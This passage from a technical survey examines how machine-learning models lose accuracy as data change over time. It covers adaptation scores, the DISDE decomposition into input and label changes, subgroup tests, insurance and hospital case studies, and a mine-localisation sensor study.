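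Iovine and colleagues applied these measures to Wild-Time's satellite images, using models trained one year at a time. In the table, synaptic intelligence limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier years, and A-GEM reuses stored examples. MoCo+SML combines image features learned without labels and a classifier built for streaming data.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Adaptation score (%) | Stability horizon (years) | Drift horizon (years) |
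|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 30.8 | 26.8 | 80.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5 | 27.1 | 75.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Standard training | 31.9 | 25.7 | 74.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| MoCo+SML | 32.8 | 21.3 | 63.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| A-GEM | 16.2 | 6.9 | 42.9 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

The adaptation score is useful here because MoCo+SML has the highest ID accuracy but reaches less than two-thirds of the accuracy attainable on later images. However, the score isn't a good way to choose a model. Fine-tuning was more accurate than synaptic intelligence on later images but got a lower adaptation score, because each method is scored against its own references and fine-tuning's were better.

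The stability horizons depend on a lenient threshold of 0.6, which allows a model to lose 40% of its attainable accuracy. The drift horizons mean very little. Iovine and colleagues looked six years ahead and entered a 7 if a model didn't cross the limit in that time. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten entries are 7s, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects that choice and doesn't support the paper's idea of a common limit at about six years. A-GEM, which kept less than half of its attainable accuracy, has nearly the same drift horizon as fine-tuning because its accuracy was too low to fall very far.

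The references also had unequal amounts of data. By Yao and colleagues' counts, 2012 has 16 times as many training images as 2007. A model trained only on 2007 will therefore do worse on 2012 images than the 2012 reference, even if the images have not changed. The adaptation score counts that difference as a failure to adapt.

Iovine and colleagues set any transfer ratio above 1 to 1. Suppose an older model scores 88% against its reference's 80% in one year, and 72% against 80% in the next. The ratios are 1.10 and 0.90, which average 1.00, but after capping they average 0.95. Capping removes random errors that favour the older model but keeps those that favour the reference. It also hides cases where older data really helps, or where a ratio above 1 would warn of a bad reference. For example, training on later patients lowered the score on Wild-Time's readmission task, but the capped ratio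 would be 1.

### The yearbooks around 1970

Iovine and colleagues seem to disagree with Yao and colleagues about the yearbooks. The MoCo+SML system's accuracy fell from about 99% to about 77% around 1970, and Iovine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to harder portraits. Yao and colleagues' results with mixed training point mainly to staleness.

The likeliest reason is that they looked at different years. The mixed-training score is an average over 1971–2013. Iovine and colleagues used Wild-Time's code, which tests each year's model on the next ten years, so if they kept that setting, their figure for 1970 describes the 1970s. Their scores put attainable accuracy in those years at about 86%. For the whole later period to average 94.57%, the other 33 years would then need an average of

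(43 × 94.57 − 10 × 86) / 33 ≈ 97.2%

which is close to the 97.99% the original network scored on its own period. The two results are therefore compatible if the portraits were hard in the 1970s and became easier again.

Holzinger and Colletti's grid supports this. Their large convolutional network scored 85.9% on portraits from 1978 even though it had trained on portraits from that year. When trained on portraits up to 2012, it scored 98.2% on those from 2013. They chose evenly spaced training years, so they didn't pick 1978 for being hard. Yao and colleagues' mixed network also did much worse in one later year, which they don't name.

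The same numbers are evidence against a broader claim by Iovine and colleagues, that the two classes became steadily harder to tell apart. A network that is about 98% accurate on portraits from 2013 can evidently still separate them. Iovine and colleagues base their claim on a two-dimensional map of image features, in which male and female portraits form separate clusters in 1955–1964 and overlap more and more afterwards. That overlap may come from out-of-date features or from reducing many dimensions to two.

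The references may also have been too weak. A single year in the early 1970s has about 465 training portraits and 52 held-out ones. If the references scored 5 points too low, attainable accuracy would be 91%, and the 22-point drop would split into 8 points of difficulty and 14 of staleness instead of 13 and 9. But a shortage of portraits can't easily explain why the 1970s stand out, because the 1950s had fewer portraits per year, and standard training on single years averaged 94.7% on held-out portraits from the same year. However, ambiguous portraits may take more examples to learn.

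Measurement error is also too small to explain the result. With 52 held-out portraits per year, a score of 86% is uncertain by about 9 points either way for a single year, but only about 3 points when averaged over ten years.

The choice of model matters more, because the claim about 1970 is based on MoCo+SML alone. Standard training's lowest adaptation score on the yearbooks, 73.1%, most likely belongs to a model trained on 1930 alone, so it probably isn't evidence of far more staleness in 1970. Standard training, fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation all have the same lowest OOD accuracy, 70.3%, and these methods should give identical models only in the first year, when there is no earlier training to build on.

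So Iovine and colleagues are probably right that the portraits after 1970 were harder, and Yao and colleagues are probably right that staleness caused most of the average drop up to 2013. To measure the size of each effect, someone could plot the accuracy of Yao and colleagues' old and mixed networks side by side for every year from 1971, after removing any test portraits that the mixed network had trained on.

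## Splitting the loss of a fixed model by reweighting its test data

Mixed training and full grids both need enough labelled later data to train another model. A team may have only a few hundred labelled recent examples, enough to measure how much accuracy its model has lost but too few to train a good replacement. Cai and colleagues designed DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition) for this situation. It keeps the model fixed and divides the lost accuracy according to the kinds of examples on which the loss occurred.

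### Comparing the same inputs in both periods

A fixed model can do worse because it meets different inputs or because the same inputs now have different labels. To separate these causes, DISDE compares the model's errors on inputs that occur in both periods. Let p(x) and q(x) be how often input x occurs in the earlier and the later period. The shared distribution is

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

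where ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. Inputs that are common in both periods get a large share, and inputs that are missing from either period get none.

Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x with the earlier period's labels, and R_Q(x) its error rate on x with the later period's labels. Let E_P, E_S and E_Q be averages over the earlier, shared and later mix of inputs. Then

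E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The left side is the ID-OOD gap, and the two averages over the shared inputs cancel on the right.

| Term | Calculation | What a large value suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard familiar inputs | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Inputs the model already found hard have become more common | Reweight the old training data |
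| Changed labels | E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | The same inputs now have different labels | Label new data, or add a missing input |
| Unfamiliar inputs | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training | Collect and label examples of those inputs |

Here is an invented example with three kinds of yearbook portrait. All figures are percentages.

| Portrait | Share, earlier | Share, later | Share, shared | Error, earlier labels | Error, later labels |
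|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 | 25 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 25 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| New style | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | 40 |

The model's error rate rises from 8% to 28.5%. On the shared mix, the error rate is 10.4% with the earlier labels and 14.4% with the later ones. Of the 20.5-point increase, 2.4 points therefore come from hard familiar inputs, 4.0 from changed labels and 14.1 from unfamiliar inputs.

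### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Real portraits don't fall into three distinct kinds, so nobody can count how often each input occurs. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict which period an input comes from. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Measure the model's average error on held-out earlier examples and on later examples.
2. Train the period classifier on inputs from both periods. Its output π(x) is the probability that x comes from the later period.
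3. Give each earlier example the weight π(x) and each later example the weight 1 − π(x). If the two periods have different numbers of examples, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the later period's share of all the examples.
4. Calculate the weighted average error in each period, which is the sum of weight times error divided by the sum of the weights.
5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

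With equal numbers of portraits from each period, a perfect period classifier would give clear portraits a 25% chance of being later, ambiguous portraits 50% and new-style portraits 100%. An earlier clear portrait then counts half as much as an earlier ambiguous one, which changes the earlier period's mix of clear and ambiguous portraits from 75:25 to the shared 60:40. Later new-style portraits get a weight of zero.

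The period classifier needs only inputs and dates, so it can also learn from later examples that nobody has labelled.

### Experiments on employment

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census records from 2018, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They built each case so that they knew the main cause of the drop in advance. The table also includes their satellite-image experiment. All figures are in percentage points, and the standard errors of the three terms are one point or less.

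| Training data → test data | Hard familiar inputs | Changed labels | Unfamiliar inputs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Only people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Too many people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Satellite images, domain adaptation | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

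The West Virginia model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same remaining inputs can have different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to changed labels. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, it was 70% accurate in Maryland. A team that didn't know the cause would see only the large changed-labels term and would have to work out which input was missing.

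In the more extreme age case, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom are still in school and therefore easy to predict. It was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed nearly all of the loss to unfamiliar inputs. A new model trained on more people of all ages was 73% accurate.

Adding the 17.4 points back to 66% shows that the original model was about 83% accurate on young people. The new model reached 73%, so it recovered only 7 of the 17 points. If 73% was the best attainable accuracy, the other 10 points come from older people being harder to predict, although DISDE attributes those points to unfamiliar inputs too.

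The milder age case suggests that 73% was too low a reference. In that case, the training data included all ages but too many young people, and the model was 69% accurate on the general population. Reweighting the same training data to match the population raised accuracy to 80%. If both cases used the same population for testing, as the description suggests, at least 80% was attainable. The loss in the extreme case would then split into about 14 points of staleness and 3 of difficulty.

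Reweighting worked in the milder case, even though the largest term was the one for unfamiliar inputs, where the suggested remedy is new data. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is often safer to add them together.

### Satellite images and a loss that moved

Cai and colleagues also applied DISDE to the land-use images in WILDS, using the same split by date. They compared standard training with DANN, a domain-adaptation method that also uses unlabelled later images. DANN trains a network to compute features (the numbers it bases its final answer on) that help predict land use but don't reveal whether an image is old or new.

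This experiment applied DISDE to each network's features instead of the raw images. With standard training, the entire loss came from the two input terms. DANN cut these terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended, but the changed-labels term rose from zero to 5.3. DANN was no more accurate on the later images than standard training.

Both networks were tested on the same images with the same labels, so the labels themselves can't explain the difference. DANN probably gave similar features to old and new images that show different kinds of land use. "Changed labels for the same inputs" then means changed labels for the same *features*, so the result can depend on the network.

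The result for standard training also shows that the input terms reveal little about difficulty. Using mixed training on this dataset, Koh and colleagues attributed about a third of a similar drop to harder images. DISDE attributes the whole drop to changed inputs, which include both the harder images and the images that a retrained model would get right.

### Changed labels that retraining can't fix

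The changed-labels term mixes staleness and difficulty too. Suppose 90% of the examples with a certain input have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. A model does best by always predicting 1 for that input. Now suppose the share of 1s falls while the inputs stay the same.

| Later share of 1s | Old model's accuracy | Best attainable accuracy | Changed-labels term | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
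| 60% | 60% | 60% | 30 points | 0 points |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 50 points | 20 points |

If the share falls to 60%, predicting 1 is still the best answer, so retraining recovers nothing. If it falls to 40%, a retrained model would predict 0 and be right 60% of the time, which recovers 20 of the 50 points lost. DISDE attributes the whole loss to changed labels in both cases, because the inputs haven't changed.

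The same split works for any input. Let B_P(x) and B_Q(x) be the lowest error rates that any model could reach on input x in the earlier and the later period. Then

R_Q(x) − R_P(x) = [B_Q(x) − B_P(x)] + [(R_Q(x) − B_Q(x)) − (R_P(x) − B_P(x))]

The first bracket is the change in unavoidable error, and the second is the change in avoidable error. DISDE estimates the average of the left side over the shared inputs. In the example, unavoidable error rises from 10% to 40% whether the share of 1s falls to 60% or to 40%. Avoidable error stays at zero in the first case and rises to 20% in the second.

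Reweighting therefore shows where a fixed model lost accuracy, but measuring how much of that accuracy a new model would regain requires retraining. A large changed-labels term is a reason to check the labels, but it doesn't guarantee that new training data will help.

A small labelled sample is sometimes enough to answer the second question for one common kind of input. With 100 later examples of that kind, the measured share of 1s has a standard error of about 5 points, which is usually small enough to tell 60% from 40%. Estimating this share amounts to retraining a model with a single parameter, and it becomes unreliable when the examples have to cover many kinds of input.

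Noise in the labels can also distort estimates of how much the labels changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tests a different estimator on artificial data with numeric labels, where the later label for each input is on average 1.0 higher than the earlier one. The estimate stayed close to 1.0 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, but it became too high when the noise was much larger than the change.

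### How often changed labels account for the loss

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies DISDE to five tabular datasets to find out which kind of change is more common. Its benchmark, WhyShift, has seven comparisons chosen to cover different mixtures of causes. The figures below are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

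| Prediction | Training data → test data | Loss in accuracy (points) | Share of loss from changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
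| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of training and test data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed labels accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. (Their introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the first of these counts.) They suspect that missing inputs are the main reason, as with education in Maryland. Unlike a photograph, which usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, a census record leaves out a great deal.

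This result mostly concerns differences between places. In the one featured comparison across time, changed labels accounted for only 13% of the loss, or about 0.8 points, and the total loss was too small to meet the 8-point cut-off. Liu and colleagues report that changed inputs were prominent only in the shifts over time, so the 87.2% figure is a poor guide to how a model ages in one place. But one dataset isn't enough to establish that changed inputs usually cause most of the loss over time.

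Accuracy on the original data also predicted accuracy on the new data better across time than between places. Liu and colleagues tested 22 training methods with 200 settings each. Differences in accuracy on the 2010 data accounted for about 75% of the variation in accuracy on the 2017 data. For the five comparisons between places, the figure ranged from 4% to 51%. Choosing a model by its held-out score is therefore riskier when the model will be used in a new place than when it will be used on later data from the same place.

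Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose labels differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They trained one model for each place on the shared inputs and used a small decision tree to describe where the two models disagreed. The disagreement was largest for college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered. Adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same addition didn't noticeably help a California model in South Dakota.

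They also tried adding 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data. Choosing them from the group with the largest disagreement improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. Knowing where the labels changed may therefore be of some use even to a team that can't retrain from scratch.

Liu and colleagues measure the benefit of retraining separately, with relative regret:

relative regret = (old model's error on the new data) / (lowest error of any model of the same kind on the new data) − 1

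If the old model is wrong 30% of the time and a retrained one 20%, relative regret is 50%. It was small for five older comparisons between demographic groups, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the relation between inputs and labels largely carries over. That is reasonable if it means that the old model is still nearly the best one. But the labels can change without raising relative regret. If the share of 1s falls from 90% to 60%, relative regret is zero because 1 is still the best prediction.

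Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared XGBoost with TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. Both models were more accurate on datasets where mainly the inputs changed than on datasets where mainly the labels changed. The two groups contain different datasets, though, and some may simply be harder. Comparing the models with each other is safer because both were tested on the same datasets. XGBoost was more accurate under both kinds of change, but its lead was smaller when mainly the inputs changed.

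### Losses hidden in subgroups

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, but does much worse for some group of patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests for such groups in two stages.

The user first chooses the smallest group worth considering and the largest acceptable loss. SHIFT tests whether any group of at least that size lost more than that amount because of changed inputs, and runs a separate test for changed labels. If it finds such a group, it then tests whether changes in one or a few variables are enough to explain the loss. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a suspicious group and the rest to test it, so it is unlikely to flag a group that looks bad only by chance.

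Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a network that predicts public health insurance coverage, trained on data from Nebraska and tested on data from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Changes related to demographic variables could explain these drops.

Retraining the network for everyone raised its AUC (multiplied by 100) from 69.2 to 73.0. Updating it only for the affected group, using the demographic variables, raised it to 74.8. The 95% confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the narrower one may not be better. Still, a fully retrained model isn't always the best available reference.

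In their hospital example, a cause of the lost accuracy was inconsistent data extraction, rather than a stale model or harder patients. A model that predicts unplanned readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little money or insurance. It lost 15.4 points on one group, which made up about 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both changed inputs and changed labels. Singh and colleagues checked the records and found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant loss in any group.

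A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the test can miss harmful changes. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each source, SHIFT detected a harmful change in inputs 94% of the time but a harmful change in labels only 56% of the time.

SHIFT changes the inputs first and the labels second, and this order can affect the result. Suppose the share of ambiguous portraits rises from 20% to 60%, the model's error on them rises from 20% to 40%, and it makes no errors on clear portraits. Its overall error then rises from 4% to 24%. If the inputs change first, they account for 8 points of the increase and the labels for 12. If the labels change first, they account for 4 points and the inputs for 16. DISDE's shared distribution attributes 7.2 points to the labels, which is between the two results.

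*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the same problem for models that outline structures in medical scans, and argues that a fair attribution has to deal with it. The problem may also affect *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which checks possible causes one after another when a credit-scoring model gets worse. *ShapShift* (2026) calls the two-way split coarse-grained and instead uses decision trees to describe the groups in which a change affected the model.

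### Conditions for a reliable split

The two periods have to share enough inputs, because DISDE compares labels only where the inputs overlap. In the extreme age case, the changed-labels term of zero therefore covers only people up to 25. The training data included no one older, so DISDE can't measure whether labels changed for older people. If the periods have no inputs in common, the method doesn't work.

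*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts DISDE to market research in which a language model plays the part of consumers, and explicitly checks for overlap. Reweighting can correct a simulated panel that has too many young city dwellers, but it can't correct the error if the simulated city dwellers are keener to buy than real ones. In tests on real survey answers, the check blocked a correction in 99 of 12,000 attempts because overlap was too low.

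The later examples also need labels, though fewer than retraining would require. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tries to estimate a model's performance, and predict the gain from repairing each problem, without current labels. It notes that input drift, which is usually monitored instead, is only weakly related to actual losses in performance. Any method without later labels still has to make assumptions about how labels change, because inputs alone can't show that the same input now has a different label.

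The period classifier has to give accurate probabilities. The three terms add up to the gap even if its probabilities are badly wrong, so a correct total is no evidence that the split is right. Cai and colleagues recommend checking that the average predicted probability matches the later period's share of the data, and that the weighted inputs from the two periods look alike. They also train the classifier on different examples from the ones it weights.

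A classifier that separates the periods almost perfectly causes a different problem, because it gives most of the weight to a few unusual examples. This could easily happen with the yearbooks, where hair, glasses and the style of the photograph all help reveal the decade. Using fewer or simpler features would increase the overlap, but as the DANN result shows, it could also move part of the loss into the changed-labels term.

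The definition of the shared distribution matters less. Cai and colleagues got similar results when they used the smaller of p(x) and q(x) instead. They advise against a version that keeps only inputs above a chosen level of overlap, because its results depended heavily on that level.

Some related methods avoid a shared distribution by training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that the extra errors a model makes on inputs unlike its training data can look like changed labels, even when only the inputs have changed. The paper's own measure uses classifiers that tell the datasets apart, so it needs no model for the task itself. However, it measures how much the data changed, and a large change may reduce a particular model's accuracy very little.

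DISDE also works only for metrics that average a score over individual examples, such as accuracy. It can't directly split a drop in F1 or worst-group accuracy, so it can't be used directly on several of the gaps published in WILDS.

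## Evidence from hospitals, insurance records and sensors

Yao and colleagues chose datasets for Wild-Time because models lost accuracy on them, so the benchmark can't show how often models go out of date. Ji and colleagues studied that question using the records of a US health insurer whose patients lived mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They selected 242 outcomes by how common they were, made up of 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal lab results and 42 kinds of procedure. For each outcome, a model predicts whether it will occur in the next three months. The models have more than 15,000 candidate inputs, mostly about the patient's last 30 days.

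### How often a year-old model falls behind

The study covers 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020, each of which is one outcome in one year. Ji and colleagues count a task as shifted only if a model trained on that year beats a model trained on the year before, with both tested on the later year. They use a five-step test to check whether this difference, the staleness loss, is above zero.

1. Train one logistic regression on the earlier year and another on the later year.
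2. Check on validation data that at least 25 patients had the outcome in each year, that each model beats guessing in its own year, and that the newer model is significantly better in the later year. If any check fails, the task doesn't count as shifted.
3. Measure the difference in AUC between the two models on a separate set of held-out patients from the later year.
4. Swap the two models' predictions for a random selection of patients, recalculate the difference, and repeat this 2,000 times. If the models are equally good, the real difference should look ordinary among the swapped ones.
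5. Correct for the large number of tests, so that only about 5% of the tasks flagged should be false alarms, and ignore any difference in AUC of 0.01 or less.

The average patient contributes 34 records, which resemble each other, so the swap in step 4 always moves all of a patient's records together.

By this test, 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) had shifted. Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary care. Each outcome has one task in 2020, so about 26% of that year's tasks had shifted, compared with fewer than 5% in earlier years. However, the test compares performance only with the previous year, so a model that lost 0.008 of AUC every year would never count as shifted, even though it would lose 0.04 over five years.

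Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of tasks had shifted for at least some subgroup of patients, but that figure is less reliable because they used the outcome to help define the subgroups. They marked the records on which the newer model's prediction was closer to the truth, then trained a decision tree to recognise such records from the patient's details and the outcome. This can make one model look better even when two models are equally good and differ only by chance. For example, model B will always do better than model A on a group made up of sick patients to whom it gives a higher risk than model A does and healthy patients to whom it gives a lower one. Testing on new patients doesn't remove this advantage, because the outcome again helps determine who belongs to the group.

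For one procedure, Ji and colleagues checked that models from different years disagreed more than models trained on different parts of the same year. Running the whole subgroup search on two models from the same year would be a more direct check. The result also depends heavily on the search method. For five common diagnoses, decision trees found 14 affected subgroups, while logistic regression and random forests found none, which is why Ji and colleagues chose decision trees.

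### How often the ordinary comparison gets it wrong

Ji and colleagues ran the ordinary comparison on the same tasks, testing whether the old model's AUC was significantly lower in the later year than in its own year. The counts below are calculated from their totals.

| | Newer model is better | Newer model isn't clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's score fell | 37 | 35 |
| Old model's score didn't clearly fall | 61 | 877 |

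The ordinary comparison flagged 72 tasks, but retraining would have brought no clear benefit in nearly half of them. It also missed 61 of the 98 tasks in which retraining would have helped.

One of the false alarms was a blood test for slow clotting. The 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better. The opposite error occurred with colonoscopies in 2020. The share of patients who had one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, and the 2019 model's AUC went up. A model trained on 2020 data scored much higher still, so the 2019 model was well below what was achievable in 2020 even though its AUC had risen.

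Both models are tested on the same patients, so the definition filters out years that are merely harder. The filter is imperfect because very noisy outcomes push both models' AUCs towards 0.5, leaving less room for a difference between them.

For headaches, Ji and colleagues published all three scores needed to split the gap, using four sets of inputs. The last two columns are differences between those scores.

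| Inputs | 2019 model in 2019 | 2019 model in 2020 | 2020 model in 2020 | Difficulty change | Staleness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 0.6377 | 0.6160 | 0.6335 | 0.0042 | 0.0175 |
| Last 365 days | 0.6844 | 0.6777 | 0.6915 | −0.0071 | 0.0138 |
| Demographics, month and drugs only | 0.5977 | 0.5812 | 0.6064 | −0.0087 | 0.0252 |
| Last 30 days, with missing items estimated | 0.6672 | 0.6491 | 0.6677 | −0.0005 | 0.0186 |

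With the original 30-day inputs, staleness accounted for about four-fifths of the drop. With 365 days of inputs, the old model's score hardly fell, but the loss from staleness was about twice the drop, because 2020 was slightly easier to predict from those inputs, which offset part of the loss. The choice of inputs also mattered more than retraining. The out-of-date model with 365 days of inputs scored 0.6777, well above the up-to-date model with 30 days.

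### Changes in record-keeping and data feeds

Some of the 98 shifts had little to do with patients' health. Laboratories use a formula to estimate from a test result how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Many of them changed formulas between 2017 and 2018, and the insurer's records list each formula's results under separate codes. A 2017 model could correctly pick out someone with poor kidney function in 2018 and still count as wrong, because the low result now appeared under a different code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both scored about 0.91 on patients from 2018. Their test correctly showed that a retrained model would do better, but it couldn't show that merging the codes would work just as well.

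Other shifts came from changes in payment. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations, and in 2019 the share of patients who had one fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure, who are more often on Medicare, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. The old model had learned that heart failure strongly predicted a consultation, which was no longer true.

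A model can also lose accuracy because live data reach it in a different form from the data it learned from. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this effect at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model estimates each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterial gut infection, while in hospital. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, using a research database that receives tidied hospital records a day to a week late. A model in daily use needs data sooner, so they built a feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

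The researchers ran the model on the live feed from July 2020 to June 2021, then extracted the same patients' records from the research database and ran the unchanged model again. The two runs differ only in the source of the data. Comparing the second run with the previous year's score, which also came from the research database, gives the effect of time.

| Patients | Source of data | AUC | Brier score |
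|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUC fell by 0.011 from the earlier year to live use. The change of feed lowered it by 0.016, and the passage of time raised it by 0.005. The Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better) rose by 0.023 because of time and by only 0.003 because of the feed.

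The two measures disagree because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, while the Brier score also depends on how high the predicted risks are. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so the Brier score here is almost entirely the squared risk that the model gave to uninfected patients. Its rise suggests that the model still ranked patients about as well but gave them higher risks overall. (Predicting a risk of 0.7% for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007, so the model's outputs weren't usable as literal probabilities in either year.)

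With only 188 infections in the live year, the AUC figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the total change runs from a loss of 0.056 to a gain of 0.033, and the effect of the feed isn't statistically significant either. Individual inputs give stronger evidence of a problem in the feed. In the first half of the live year, replacing the feed's record of past medication with the research database's version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. Doctors often change or cancel medication orders, and the database holds the later version. The feed also failed on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 hospital stays for which the two sources gave very different risks, 41 included many of those days.

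Retraining on more recent records from the research database would not fix these faults. Repairing the feed, or training on the data as they looked when the model had to use them, would make more sense. The main problem was neither an out-of-date model nor harder patients, as was also the case with the hospital records in which Singh and colleagues found mismatched counts of emergency visits.

Ötles and colleagues didn't train a model on patients from 2020–21, so their model could have become somewhat outdated despite the small gain over time. They suspect that the pandemic made the task easier, because stricter hygiene prevented many infections that patients would have caught from others, so a larger share of the remaining cases were easy to predict. If so, a model trained on the newer patients might have scored higher than 0.783.

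### Inputs that appear and disappear

In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) examined data from cancer registries that changed what they recorded several times. One task was to predict whether a lung cancer patient would survive five years, using data on 457,695 US patients diagnosed between 1975 and 2013. For each year, they trained a model and tested it on every later year.

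In 1983 the registries introduced a set of codes for how far the cancer had spread, and the AUC jumped. By 1988 a new set had replaced it, and the AUC jumped again. In 2003 the registries dropped the second set, and several models suddenly did much worse.

Losing an informative input makes prediction harder for any model, so part of such a drop may be a change in difficulty. But Zhou and colleagues also compared models trained on all earlier years with models trained on only the latest four. The four-year models, whose training data no longer reached back before 1988, lost accuracy after 2003. The full-history models hadn't seen any data from after 2003 either, but they avoided the drop because they had learned from older patients how to predict survival without the codes. The remaining inputs therefore held enough information to avoid the drop, and the four-year models lost accuracy because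 they relied on the missing codes.

In other medical data, the AUC changed little over time for chest X-rays, patients waiting for a liver transplant, and deaths in intensive care. The intensive-care records come from MIMIC, the same collection on which Wild-Time's model for hospital deaths lost 18 points. But Zhou and colleagues used only each patient's first stay, so their model couldn't score well by recognising returning patients.

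### A 47-point fall that came mostly from scoring

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested whether a smartphone can locate itself in an old German silver mine. Ore in the rock slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a neural network learns the pattern for each stretch of tunnel. The network chooses among 95 classes, most of which combine a stretch of about 25 metres with a walking direction. Its score is macro precision, which is the share of its predictions of each class that are right, averaged over all classes.

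Platte and colleagues returned 34 months later with a newer phone and tested the old networks without retraining them. For networks that used the three components of the field along the phone's own axes, the typical score fell from 65.6% to 18.7%. They give the fall as 47.0 points, calculated from unrounded scores, and split it into three parts.

Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. The other 53 counted as zero, which lowered the result by 23.5 points, from 42.2% on the accessible classes to 18.7% overall.

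The original markers in the tunnels were also gone. The team had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, so the boundaries between neighbouring stretches may have moved. Counting a prediction of a neighbouring stretch as correct raises the score to 63.6%, which accounts for another 21.4 points and leaves 2.1 points unexplained.

The table includes a second version of the input, which describes the field by its horizontal and vertical components relative to the ground. The total and first two parts for this version follow from its published scores. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

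| | Phone's axes | Horizontal and vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| Score after 34 months, all 95 classes | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| Apparent fall | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Due to missing classes | 23.5 | 19.9 |
| Due to accepting neighbouring stretches | 21.4 | 16.5 |
| Remaining loss | 2.1 | 14.0 |

The remaining 14.0 points are therefore part of a fall of about 50 points, not the 47.0-point fall. Both versions describe the same walks through the mine and contain the same magnetic information, since one is a rotation of the other. A change in the mine's magnetic field can't by itself explain why one network lost 2.1 points and the other 14.0. The difference must also depend on what each network had learned to rely on.

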